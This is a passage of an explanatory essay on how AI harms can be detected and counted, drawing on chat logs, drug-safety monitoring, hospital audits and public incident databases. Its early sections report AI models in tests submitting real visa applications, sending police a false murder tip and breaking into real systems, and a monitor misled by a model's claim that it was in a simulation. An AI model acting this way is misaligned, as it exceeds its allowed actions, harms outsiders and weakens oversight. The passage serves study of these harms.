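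Some claims can't be checked against public sources, such as the statement that a certain man in London has type 2 diabetes. But a tool that summarizes documents receives the original, and if the log keeps both the original and the summary, a grader can compare them. In the London case, the grader would have found a diagnosis in the summary that the original didn't support. This may be the most promising use of logs for protecting third parties, since it works even if neither the patient nor the practice notices the error.

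### Searching old logs for actions nobody complained about

Models increasingly act as agents, which fill in forms, run programs and use websites. Their logs record what they did as well as what they wrote, so a developer can search the logs for actions the models should not have taken.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Hoefer (2026) described one such case in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed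 none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic reported the case to the government rather than learning of it from the State Department. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), which names no source for this, reviewers found the visa applications by reading transcripts, the records of what the model did in each test. One application dated from May and the other 19 from August, so Anthropic might have prevented the later ones if someone had caught the first at the time.

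Anthropic found another case in the same period. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was assigned to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying anything, but not submitting forms.

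The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it and the police had no reason to complain. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the department in early October. The department called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that seems fair for these two. But a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, who would have had no way to know a model had written it.

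In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it came across a set that the scan had mistakenly left out. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

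The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. They had taken place in seven test runs. A random sample of 100,000 transcripts would have had only about a one in 700 chance of including any of those runs, so a developer has to know what trace to look for to find events this rare.

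The fourth incident had stayed hidden because nobody had looked at the right transcripts, and a better classifier would not have helped. The false police tip also came to light only after Anthropic had published the results of the wider search, on September 9. The tip doesn't contradict those results, because the search was for much more serious behaviour, but the finding that there was nothing else applies only to that kind of behaviour.

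All of these were Anthropic's own tests, so the company could keep the full record and read it without intruding on any customer. It has much less freedom to keep and read the logs of ordinary users, though most harm presumably happens in ordinary use.

### What the logs leave out

The consequences of a conversation usually begin after it ends, so the log of the traveller's visa question would look the same whether or not she learned the truth in time. Tamkin and colleagues list this as one of Clio's fundamental limits, since it analyses what happens in conversations but not what people do as a result. A developer can use logs to count conversations and find what share contained an error, but can rarely tell what share of those errors hurt someone.

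The grader can also make the same mistake as the model it is grading. If Claude gets a fact about a drug wrong and another Claude model checks the answer from memory, the checker may well approve it. Giving the grader sources to consult should help, and so might using another company's model, though models trained on much of the same text could share some errors. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it tested whether some of its newer monitors would have caught the break-ins. These monitors read the model's written reasoning, and they missed the incident that worried the company most. The reasoning stated firmly that the model was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

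The people who check logs never see much of how a model is used. The published Clio results excluded business customers and everyone who used Claude through the API, which lets other companies build Claude into their products. Anthropic does examine some API traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations whose agreements say it will not retain their data. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want such agreements, and an AI error there is likely to affect a third party. When Anthropic doesn't retain the data, only the deployer can check for these errors.

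Developers of open-weight models publish them as files that anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the developers get no logs when someone uses one, for example to write medical summaries. An estimate from another company's chatbot may not apply, because the model and its users are different.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, often because they would rather not tell a person. A company that searches those conversations for signs of harm is searching some of the most private writing its users produce. Users may not realize that the company does this, and those who do may stop confiding. Someone with suicidal thoughts who fears that a stranger will read the conversation might say nothing, and would then get no help and be missing from any estimate of harm. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find a system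 like Clio invasive and trust the company less. They also mention that a summary can expose a community without identifying anyone in it.

Tamkin and colleagues reply that aggregate analysis lets a company learn about harm while people read very few conversations. Staff can see that a problem exists and how large it is without seeing whose problem it is. Clio collects no more than it needs and does not sort conversations by location. Because the techniques already existed and other companies could use them quietly, Tamkin and colleagues think it is better to describe them openly and debate the rules. If companies don't look, people who are being harmed may go unnoticed.

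The reply is convincing for questions such as how many users show signs of a crisis, if the privacy protections work. Three of Clio's four layers of protection rely on a language model to follow an instruction or spot a private detail, and Tamkin and colleagues admit that the layers could fail together. The tests in *Clio* found no leaks, but they don't mathematically guarantee privacy, and tests on ordinary conversations may not show what a determined attacker could do. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output.

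It is less convincing when the aim is to find individual cases, because the company then has to remove some of the protections. In the worked example, a human reviewer confirming 90 real cases would also have to read 1,000 conversations in which nothing was wrong. A second model could screen the flags first, so that no human would read most of those 1,000 conversations, but it would also miss some of the real cases.

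Retention raises a similar conflict. Deleting conversations quickly protects users' privacy, but some harms take months to discover. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, and could do so only because it still had the transcripts. Anonymous records have a drawback too. If a company discovers that its model told several thousand people the wrong dose of a medicine, it can fix the model, but it can't warn those people unless it kept a way to identify them.

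## How does medicine find harms that nobody reports?

A patient's medical record continues after treatment, whereas a conversation log stops when the user leaves. The record usually shows which medicines the patient took, what illnesses came afterwards, and whether a doctor thought the two were connected. Researchers can therefore search records for harms and check how many were reported. They have done this for decades with drug reactions and hospital injuries, and have usually found that most harms go unreported.

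### The route of a drug report

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before selling it, so regulators expect to learn of more side effects later. Pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines, relies heavily on spontaneous reporting, in which a regulator provides a way to report suspected harms and waits for people to use it.

In the United States, patients and clinicians can report a suspected drug reaction directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer, which passes reports on to the FDA. According to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, manufacturers have 15 days to send an expedited report when a reaction is serious and missing from the drug's label. These reports all go into one database, which held about 24 million reports according to FDA slides. The agency is now merging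 it into a newer system that it updates daily, according to the National Library of Medicine.

In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) explain that the Swiss regulator requires only four items for a valid report: a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and a reaction. They still had to drop three of their own cases because the records didn't identify the drug well enough, including one in which the patient had taken an unspecified "Ayurvedic medication".

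To judge whether the drug caused the reaction, an assessor also needs the dose, the patient's other medicines, and the time from the first dose to the reaction. Reports often lack these details. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 999 Brazilian reports, of which only 4.4% were complete enough to assess the cause. Reports from other countries were much more complete, though the studies used different standards.

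The number of reports also depends on the reporting rules. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, divided each year's reports by the number of patients with outpatient prescriptions. The rate rose from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, mainly because the rules changed and not because German medicines had become twice as dangerous. From November 2017 drug companies had to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database, and most of the increase came from non-serious reports by consumers. The rate for serious reactions stayed at about 3 per 10,000 from 2012 to 2020.

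### How many reactions go unreported

To measure the shortfall, researchers count reactions without relying on reports, by monitoring a group of patients closely or reading their records, and then check which ones reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 such studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

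The 94% figure is the median result of very different studies, not the share of all drug reactions that go unreported. The middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. At 82%, each report represents between five and six reactions, while at 98% it represents 50. Multiplying a count of reports by a standard factor could easily give an estimate several times too high or too low.

Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in general practice, where five studies gave a median of 80% unreported, against 95% for reactions of all kinds. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Even a reaction that doctors can hardly overlook may go unreported, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, usually because of a drug. Aung and colleagues cite a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, only 4% of which had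 been reported to the national monitoring programme. They also cite a single Australian hospital that had reported 72% of its severe skin reactions.

Dubrall and colleagues think most of the older studies are out of date because reporting duties have changed and reports have multiplied. But the recent Swiss figures are no better. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put someone in hospital. Between 2018 and 2022, the four hospitals that Weber and colleagues studied sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. They sent 62 in one record year and an average of about seven a year in the other four.

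The team then looked for cases in the hospitals' own data. After a patient goes home, hospital staff give each diagnosis a standard code, and some codes indicate that a drug caused the illness. The researchers used these codes to select admissions from the second half of 2023, then read patients' charts until they had confirmed 200 cases, which took 814 charts. They estimated that the four hospitals have roughly 500 such admissions a year. Not all 18 of the usual reports concerned admissions, but even if they had, about 96% of these admissions would have gone unreported.

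Checking a chart took a median of one minute, and preparing and sending a report took eight. The hospitals could probably have done this years earlier if it had been somebody's job to look. But the codes depend on a doctor having connected the illness with a drug, so a patient whose drug reaction was mistaken for a stomach bug isn't among the 500.

Asking patients directly can reveal a much larger gap, because they mention things that no doctor would write down. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Mexican drug company tried this with two of its eye medicines. For one of them, a glaucoma drop, staff phoned 246 patients in Peru up to three times in the 60 days after they started treatment. The patients had 94 reactions, or about 64 for every 10,000 daily doses. The company had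 received 75 spontaneous reports about the same drops over five and a half years in 13 countries, from 195 million daily doses sold. At the rate found in Peru, that is one report for about every 16,600 reactions.

The comparison is rough, since patients don't use every dose that a company sells and the phone survey was small. All 94 reactions found by phone were also mild, and most were eye irritation that the label already mentioned, so the company probably didn't need a report of each one. About a quarter of the spontaneous reports described moderate or severe reactions, and a quarter described something missing from the label, compared with 3% of the reactions found by phone. People had tended to report what was bad or surprising, which is useful for discovering new dangers but gives a poor picture of the usual ones.

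### Why patients and clinicians stay silent

In 1976 the British doctor Bill Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors don't report adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies. "Ignorance", which includes not recognizing a reaction and believing that only serious ones need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies. "Lethargy", which includes lack of time, came up in 85%. However, in the studies that mentioned each reason, an average of 38% of respondents gave ignorance and 33% gave lethargy.

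Others feared looking foolish for reporting only a suspicion, or thought it nearly impossible to be sure that a drug had caused the reaction. In another survey, cited by Aung and colleagues, 76% of physicians said one reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known. This is sensible for one doctor with one patient, since the regulator learns little from another report that a drug causes nausea. But if every doctor reasons this way, nobody will notice when a well-known reaction becomes more common.

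Much less research exists on patients. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies. The most common reason for not reporting was again ignorance. People didn't recognize the reaction or didn't know they could report it. Some thought reporting was the doctor's job, and others assumed any drug on sale must be safe. In the three studies that found a link with education, more educated people were more likely to report.

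### Checking hospitals against their own records

The most thorough comparison of actual harm with known harm comes from US hospitals. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services audits Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Its reviewers read the medical records of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harms from medical care. A quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients had suffered at least one, and better care could have prevented 43% of the harms.

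OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had known about the harms. The main result is in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, and the details come from several news outlets. Hospitals answered for 266 of the 299 harms. Of those 266, they had captured 94 (35%) through incident reporting systems or other surveillance and missed 49%. OIG couldn't tell whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harms than temporary ones.

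The most common reason, given for 46% of the missed events, was that staff saw the event as a known complication or side effect rather than as harm, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. For another 20%, staff said they couldn't separate the harm from the patient's underlying disease. For 16%, recording that kind of event was not standard practice, and some hospitals required it only for serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff said their system should have caught the event in only 8% of cases, so most of the misses happened while the systems were working as the hospitals intended.

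Few of the captured events led to any change. OIG had enough information on 48 of them to tell whether the hospital had investigated. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the 17 led to an improvement such as staff training.

Hospitals reported even fewer of the harms to outside bodies. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals had reported 5 of those. They reported another 7 voluntarily. Outside bodies therefore received reports of 12 of the 266 harms, or fewer than 5%, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organizations. The required state reports that hospitals failed to make included two for events that contributed to patients' deaths.

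One hospital didn't report an infection because it believed the patient already had it on arrival. OIG's physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. The staff knew about the reporting rule but disagreed with the reviewers about the cause.

An earlier HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), gave a much worse result. It examined 293 harms to patients discharged in October 2008. Incident reporting systems had captured 40 of them, or 14%, including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. The main reason was the same. For 62% of all the events, administrators thought staff hadn't seen anything they needed to report. Staff had reported every patient fall, but only 1 of 17 harms related to catheters. Unlike a fall, which happens at a particular moment and is plainly an accident,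 an infection develops over days and is common enough to seem normal.

Hospitals have probably improved since then, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2012 study counted only incident reporting systems, which depend mostly on staff sending in reports. The 2025 study also counted record reviews and automatic monitoring, which were the usual ways hospitals had caught the 94 events.

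In the earlier study, medical coders and nurses first screened all the records for signs of trouble, such as a new diagnosis that wasn't present on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases. Because OIG had used a random sample of patients, it could estimate the nationwide rate of harm, including harm that no patient, nurse or doctor had complained about.

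### Searching the reports for a pattern

Reading records is slow, and no country can do it for every patient and every drug, so regulators also search the reports they receive. One common technique, disproportionality analysis, tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

Suppose a database contains 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 are about drug X. Liver failure appears in 30 of the reports about drug X, compared with 200 of the 99,000 reports about all other drugs.

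| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

If drug X were like the others, about 0.2% of its reports, or two, would name liver failure. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio, which divides the odds of liver failure among reports on drug X by the odds among reports on the other drugs:

(30 / 970) ÷ (200 / 98,800) ≈ 15.3

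The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 23, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Somebody should now read the 30 reports.

The regulator can do this calculation without knowing how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. If people report 6% of all reactions to all drugs, every number in the table is 6% of its true value, and the ratio stays the same. The method fails when the share reported differs between cells, which publicity can easily cause.

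The FDA slides list media attention among the factors that affect reporting. If a newspaper links drug X to liver failure, for example, doctors might remember old cases, patients might recognize their own, and 60 more reports might come in. The top row of the table would become 90 and 970, and the odds ratio would rise to about 46, although the drug had hurt nobody new. Publicity can also hide a problem. If the newspaper wrote about nausea instead and 2,000 people reported it, the top row would become 30 and 2,970, and the odds ratio for liver failure would fall to about 5.

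A high ratio doesn't show that the drug caused the reaction, because people may take drug X for a disease that itself damages the liver. The ratio also doesn't give the risk to a patient, since the 30 reports could come from 3,000 users or 3 million. A drug with few other side effects can have a high ratio because people have little else to report about it. Gerald Dal Pan, a senior FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA Launches Searchable Adverse Event Database*, warned that the data can help identify safety signals but cannot show whether a drug caused a reaction or how often the reaction occurs.

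### Why reports missed the heart attacks from rofecoxib

Spontaneous reports are best at revealing rare, distinctive reactions. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* argues for keeping them even as hospitals adopt automated searches, because many discoveries begin with one clinician who finds an event odd enough to report. Spontaneous reports are much worse at revealing that a drug makes a common illness more common.

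The best-known example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck began selling in the United States in 1999 under the name Vioxx. Merck sold it mainly for arthritis and promoted it as easier on the stomach than older drugs. A trial published in 2000 found four or five times as many heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right.

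In September 2004 Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide after a trial testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. Of about 2,600 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. By then tens of millions of people had taken the drug. Doctors had been treating heart attacks in rofecoxib patients without any reason to suspect the drug, but trials exposed the danger.

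Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a million people in their sixties take a new drug for a year. Without it, 8,000 of them would have a heart attack. The drug raises the risk by half, so 12,000 have one. It also causes 50 cases of a liver disease that would otherwise affect one person in the group.

A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would expect 0.4 heart attacks a year among them without it and 0.6 with it, a difference too small to notice. Nothing about an individual heart attack shows whether it is one of the 4,000 extra cases, and when the patient is in his sixties with high blood pressure, his age and blood pressure already explain it. The liver disease is easier to detect because the regulator would expect to see it in only one person in a million. Even if 94% of cases go unreported, the regulator gets about three reports. The reports would therefore reveal the liver disease,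 even though the drug causes 80 times as many heart attacks.

Disproportionality analysis wouldn't help much. Even if reporting rates were uniform, a 50% increase in risk would produce an odds ratio of only about 1.5, and the example above shows how much a newspaper story can change that ratio.

### Linked records and the Sentinel system

To find the extra heart attacks, researchers have to compare the rate among people taking the drug with the rate among similar people who aren't. In the invented example, if they followed 100,000 people on the drug and 100,000 off it, they would find about 1,200 heart attacks in the first group and 800 in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. With 1,000 people in each group, they would find about 12 and 8, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers therefore need records of both the drug and the outcome for a great many patients.

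Health insurers have records of prescriptions and hospital stays because they pay for them. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian insurer that also runs hospitals, to study the painkiller rofecoxib. In *The Lancet* in 2005, they reported about 8,100 cases of serious heart disease among 1.4 million people who had taken rofecoxib or similar painkillers. The risk was 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a rival drug of the same class. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States. The researchers could find this harm even if nobody had suspected the drug at the time, because pharmacies had recorded the prescriptions and hospitals had recorded the diagnoses.

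This is active surveillance, which means looking for harm in records or samples without waiting for a report. In 2007, partly in response to rofecoxib, Congress told the FDA to build a permanent system for it. The result is Sentinel, which can search the records of more than 100 million people. The records stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them, and a study works roughly like this:

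1. Each organization converts its records into the same format, with dates for every prescription, diagnosis and hospital stay.
2. The FDA chooses a drug, a comparison drug and an outcome, such as heart attacks.
3. A coordinating centre writes a program that finds new users of each drug, matches or adjusts for things like age and previous illness, and counts the outcomes that follow.
4. Each organization runs the program on its own computers and sends back summary figures, and the centre combines them.

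Sentinel can also show that an alarm was false or incomplete. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received a large number of reports of serious bleeding, some of it fatal. Doctors had known for half a century that warfarin, the older alternative, causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it in patients taking warfarin. The FDA checked Sentinel's pilot version and found no more bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. That analysis adjusted little for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of 134,000 Medicare patients did, and found fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin, but more bleeding in the stomach and gut.

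Insurance records leave out most medicines that people buy without a prescription, and illnesses for which nobody sees a doctor. The eye irritation from the phone survey would hardly appear in them. Analysts also usually have to decide which outcome to look for, so a harm that nobody has thought of may go unnoticed in the data.

### What carries over to AI

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call drug surveillance the closest analogue to tracking the slow harms that AI may do to people at different ages. In both cases, tests before release are too small or too narrow, millions of people then use the product, and the maker relies on voluntary reports to learn what went wrong. But drug surveillance also depends on some features of medicines that AI systems lack.

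Researchers could add up years of rofecoxib cases because a drug is a fixed substance, and a 25 mg tablet was the same in 2003 as in 1999. A chatbot can change overnight under the same name, as ChatGPT did twice within a week in April 2025. Suppose people send 100 reports a day about a chatbot, and 2% of them mention dangerous medical advice. A faulty update then raises the share to 30% for four days before the developer reverses it. If each report records the chatbot's version, the fault is obvious, because 120 of the 400 reports on the faulty version mention dangerous advice. If the reports give only the product's name and the year, the share for that year rises from 2% to just 2.3%.

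The version number alone may not be enough. OpenAI first responded to the flattery problem by changing the system prompt, not the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model also adds its own instructions, documents and tools. A useful report would need the date and time, the product, the model version and, if possible, the output itself. Most users couldn't supply all of that, so the software would have to attach it.

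Pharmacies also record who received which drug, at what dose and when, and Sentinel gets its exposure figures from these records. An AI developer can count its own conversations, but it doesn't know which of them influenced a decision, and the same person may have asked other chatbots too. Third parties, such as the London patient, are even harder to trace.

Medicine also relies on clinicians, who see patients again, can recognize an unusual illness, and record it in files that others can search. Someone who loses money because of a chatbot's tax advice has no one in that role. There is no agreed list of AI harms comparable to the codes for diseases, and such a list would have to cover everything from a wrong dose to a ruined friendship.

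A suspected error is easier to retest in AI than in medicine. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a reaction may stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, but giving it again to make sure could be dangerous. A developer that has kept the conversation and the old model can run the same request a hundred times, then try it on the new version, without hurting anyone. These tests can show how often the model makes the error, but not whether the error caused the harm.

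Spontaneous reporting is the easiest method to copy, and several proposals for AI reporting systems copy it. Medicine's experience suggests that such a system would be good at catching strange, dramatic failures but would often miss a small increase in ordinary misfortunes, such as tax penalties or break-ups. Disproportionality analysis would work on the same reports if each one included the AI system's version and used shared categories of harm. It would work best on reports pooled from several developers, since a company with only its own reports can compare its versions but can't tell whether all of them are unusually bad. News coverage would distort the results for AI at least as much as it does for drugs.

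A system like Sentinel for AI would need records that show both the use of a tool and what happened to the person afterwards. Hospitals come closest to having such records. If a note-writing tool marked each entry it drafted with its name and version, a hospital could compare later medication errors or readmissions between patients with and without such entries. It could run the analysis itself and send the developer only totals, as Sentinel's partners do. Few makers seem to be preparing for this. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. No such link between use and outcome exists for chatbots that people use at home, and creating one would mean attaching private conversations to medical or financial records.

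Comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't would also need care, because the two groups differ in other ways. Developers could avoid part of this problem by releasing updates to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, as they already do in A/B tests, and comparing the groups on harms as well as approval.

The hospital audit may be the most useful model for organizations that use AI on other people's behalf, such as clinics, insurers and benefits offices, because it doesn't depend on reports or on suspicion of a particular fault. Reviewers would take a random sample of cases in which staff had used an AI tool and look for harms by comparing what the tool wrote with the original documents and with what later happened to the person. They would then ask the organization and the developer which of those harms they already knew about. The reviewers would need complete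 case files, a record of which cases involved AI, and a definition of harm that includes harms the staff have come to regard as normal.

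## What do public AI incident databases show, and can their counts become rates?

Hospital audits and searches of chat logs need private records, so people without access to those records mostly rely on public incident databases, which collect AI harms largely from the news. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD. Both can show that a certain kind of harm has happened, but using them to learn how often it happens is much harder.

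### How an event gets into a database

The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting links to reports of events, usually news articles. An editor decides whether each report describes a harm or near harm involving an AI system, then either opens a new numbered incident or adds the report to an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit what they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or run searches.

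The OECD's monitor is automatic. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD, about 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model removes the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and if the articles' labels differ from the event's, the monitor uses the most common label. Between 10 and 30 events a day remain (the OECD's description gives both figures). Another model writes a summary of each and checks whether the event is already on the list.

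By October 19, 2026, the OECD's *AIM* held about 18,500 incidents and hazards. The highest incident number on the AI Incident Database's home page in mid-November was 1828. Many of AIM's entries aren't harms, so its total being about ten times that number doesn't mean it recorded ten times as many harms. Of the 16 entries dated October 19, six were hazards, including a YouTube feature still in testing, a planned data centre in Nova Scotia, and a warning about superintelligent AI from Elon Musk and others.

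The monitor also tends to count the same event more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, and anything published later is likely to become a separate entry. A suicide might make the news in March, lead to a lawsuit in September and come up again the next year in a feature about chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. Only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

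Human editors avoid most of this duplication, but incidents still differ widely in how much harm they involve. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one entry for an Arizona college graduation where an AI name-reader reportedly skipped some graduates and got other graduates' names wrong.

### Which harms make the news

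To get into a database, a harm has to come to light through the steps described in the first section and then interest a journalist. Mengesha and colleagues think the harms most likely to be included are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously due to AI, with English-speaking victims who have the means to publicize what happened. A fatal crash involving a driverless car, for example, is almost certain to be listed.

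At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalizes everyone in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

The recent entries fit this description fairly well. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political manipulation for 25, and robotaxis, robots and other physical systems for 18. Only five concerned jobs, prices or the profiling of individuals. Eleven were chatbot incidents, most involving violence, suicide or delusions. The database is unlikely ever to include an error such as a chatbot overlooking a tax deduction.

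Another 19 incidents were errors in court filings, policy papers, journalism and similar documents. Made-up citations are probably so common among them because opposing lawyers and judges look citations up, and courts publish their decisions. Professions where nobody checks, or where the checks stay private, could be making just as many errors without appearing in the database.

The list also depends on where the editors look. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The Balkans were prominent in his roundup for the previous three months for the same reason. Other small countries would probably produce similar clusters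 if someone searched their newspapers as thoroughly.

News coverage also depends on what journalists find newsworthy. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and with political leaning. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. It rightly describes these as patterns in media coverage, since a theme's share can shrink while the harm grows if journalists have moved on.

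The databases can influence the news in turn. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a story whose headline cited a "study" for the claim that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Readers of such a story may be quicker to recognize and report the next deepfake, which would raise the count.

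### A test against California's collision reports

Most AI harms have no fuller record to compare the databases with, but self-driving car collisions do. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their cars' mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's monthly collision counts with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded 0 to 22 collisions.

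The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123 on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. Journalists may take a while to report a collision, so the team also shifted one series against the other. The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, still not statistically significant. The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but calculates its results over 85 months, so one of the two must be wrong.

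The team also tested whether the database could at least identify the general state of affairs. They defined six phases that a type of harm might go through, from no known cases through rapid growth to rare and under control, and used the same rules to assign each month of each series to a phase. The two series agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, compares the improvement over chance with the largest improvement possible:

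(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The database and the state's series were in the same phase in 13 of the 85 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, so the rules put those months in the "no known cases" phase, but they never put the state's series in that phase.

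The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows how database counts and recorded collisions can move in opposite directions. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions in state records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the burst of news coverage. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the database did not reflect the drop in collisions.

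The comparison is slightly unfair to the database because the two sources cover different events, so they would disagree even if both were complete. The database includes events outside California and some involving Teslas, which had a human driver supervising, while the state's records include collisions too minor for any newspaper to report. Even so, the monthly incident count would have been hardly better than guessing for judging whether collisions in California were rising or falling.

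Abraham and colleagues accept that the counts failed, but they argue that a well-informed person can still learn a lot by reading the entries. They set aside reports about Teslas and the few small trials outside California, then read the rest for signs of change. They picked out three dates: Waymo's first listed incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its departure in October 2023. They considered this enough to locate two of the most important shifts in California's data.

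The entries plausibly contain information that a monthly total loses. But the readers were Abraham and colleagues themselves, who had also analysed the state's data, and they didn't test a panel of independent readers. The dates they found are also dates when companies started or stopped driving. They say these are changes in how much the cars were used, not in how dangerous each mile was. To address the danger per mile, they assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe. That may be true of self-driving cars, but it is hard to rely on for chatbots, because an update made GPT-4o worse overnight.

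### Three quantities in one count

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

listed incidents = uses × harms per use × chance that a harm gets listed

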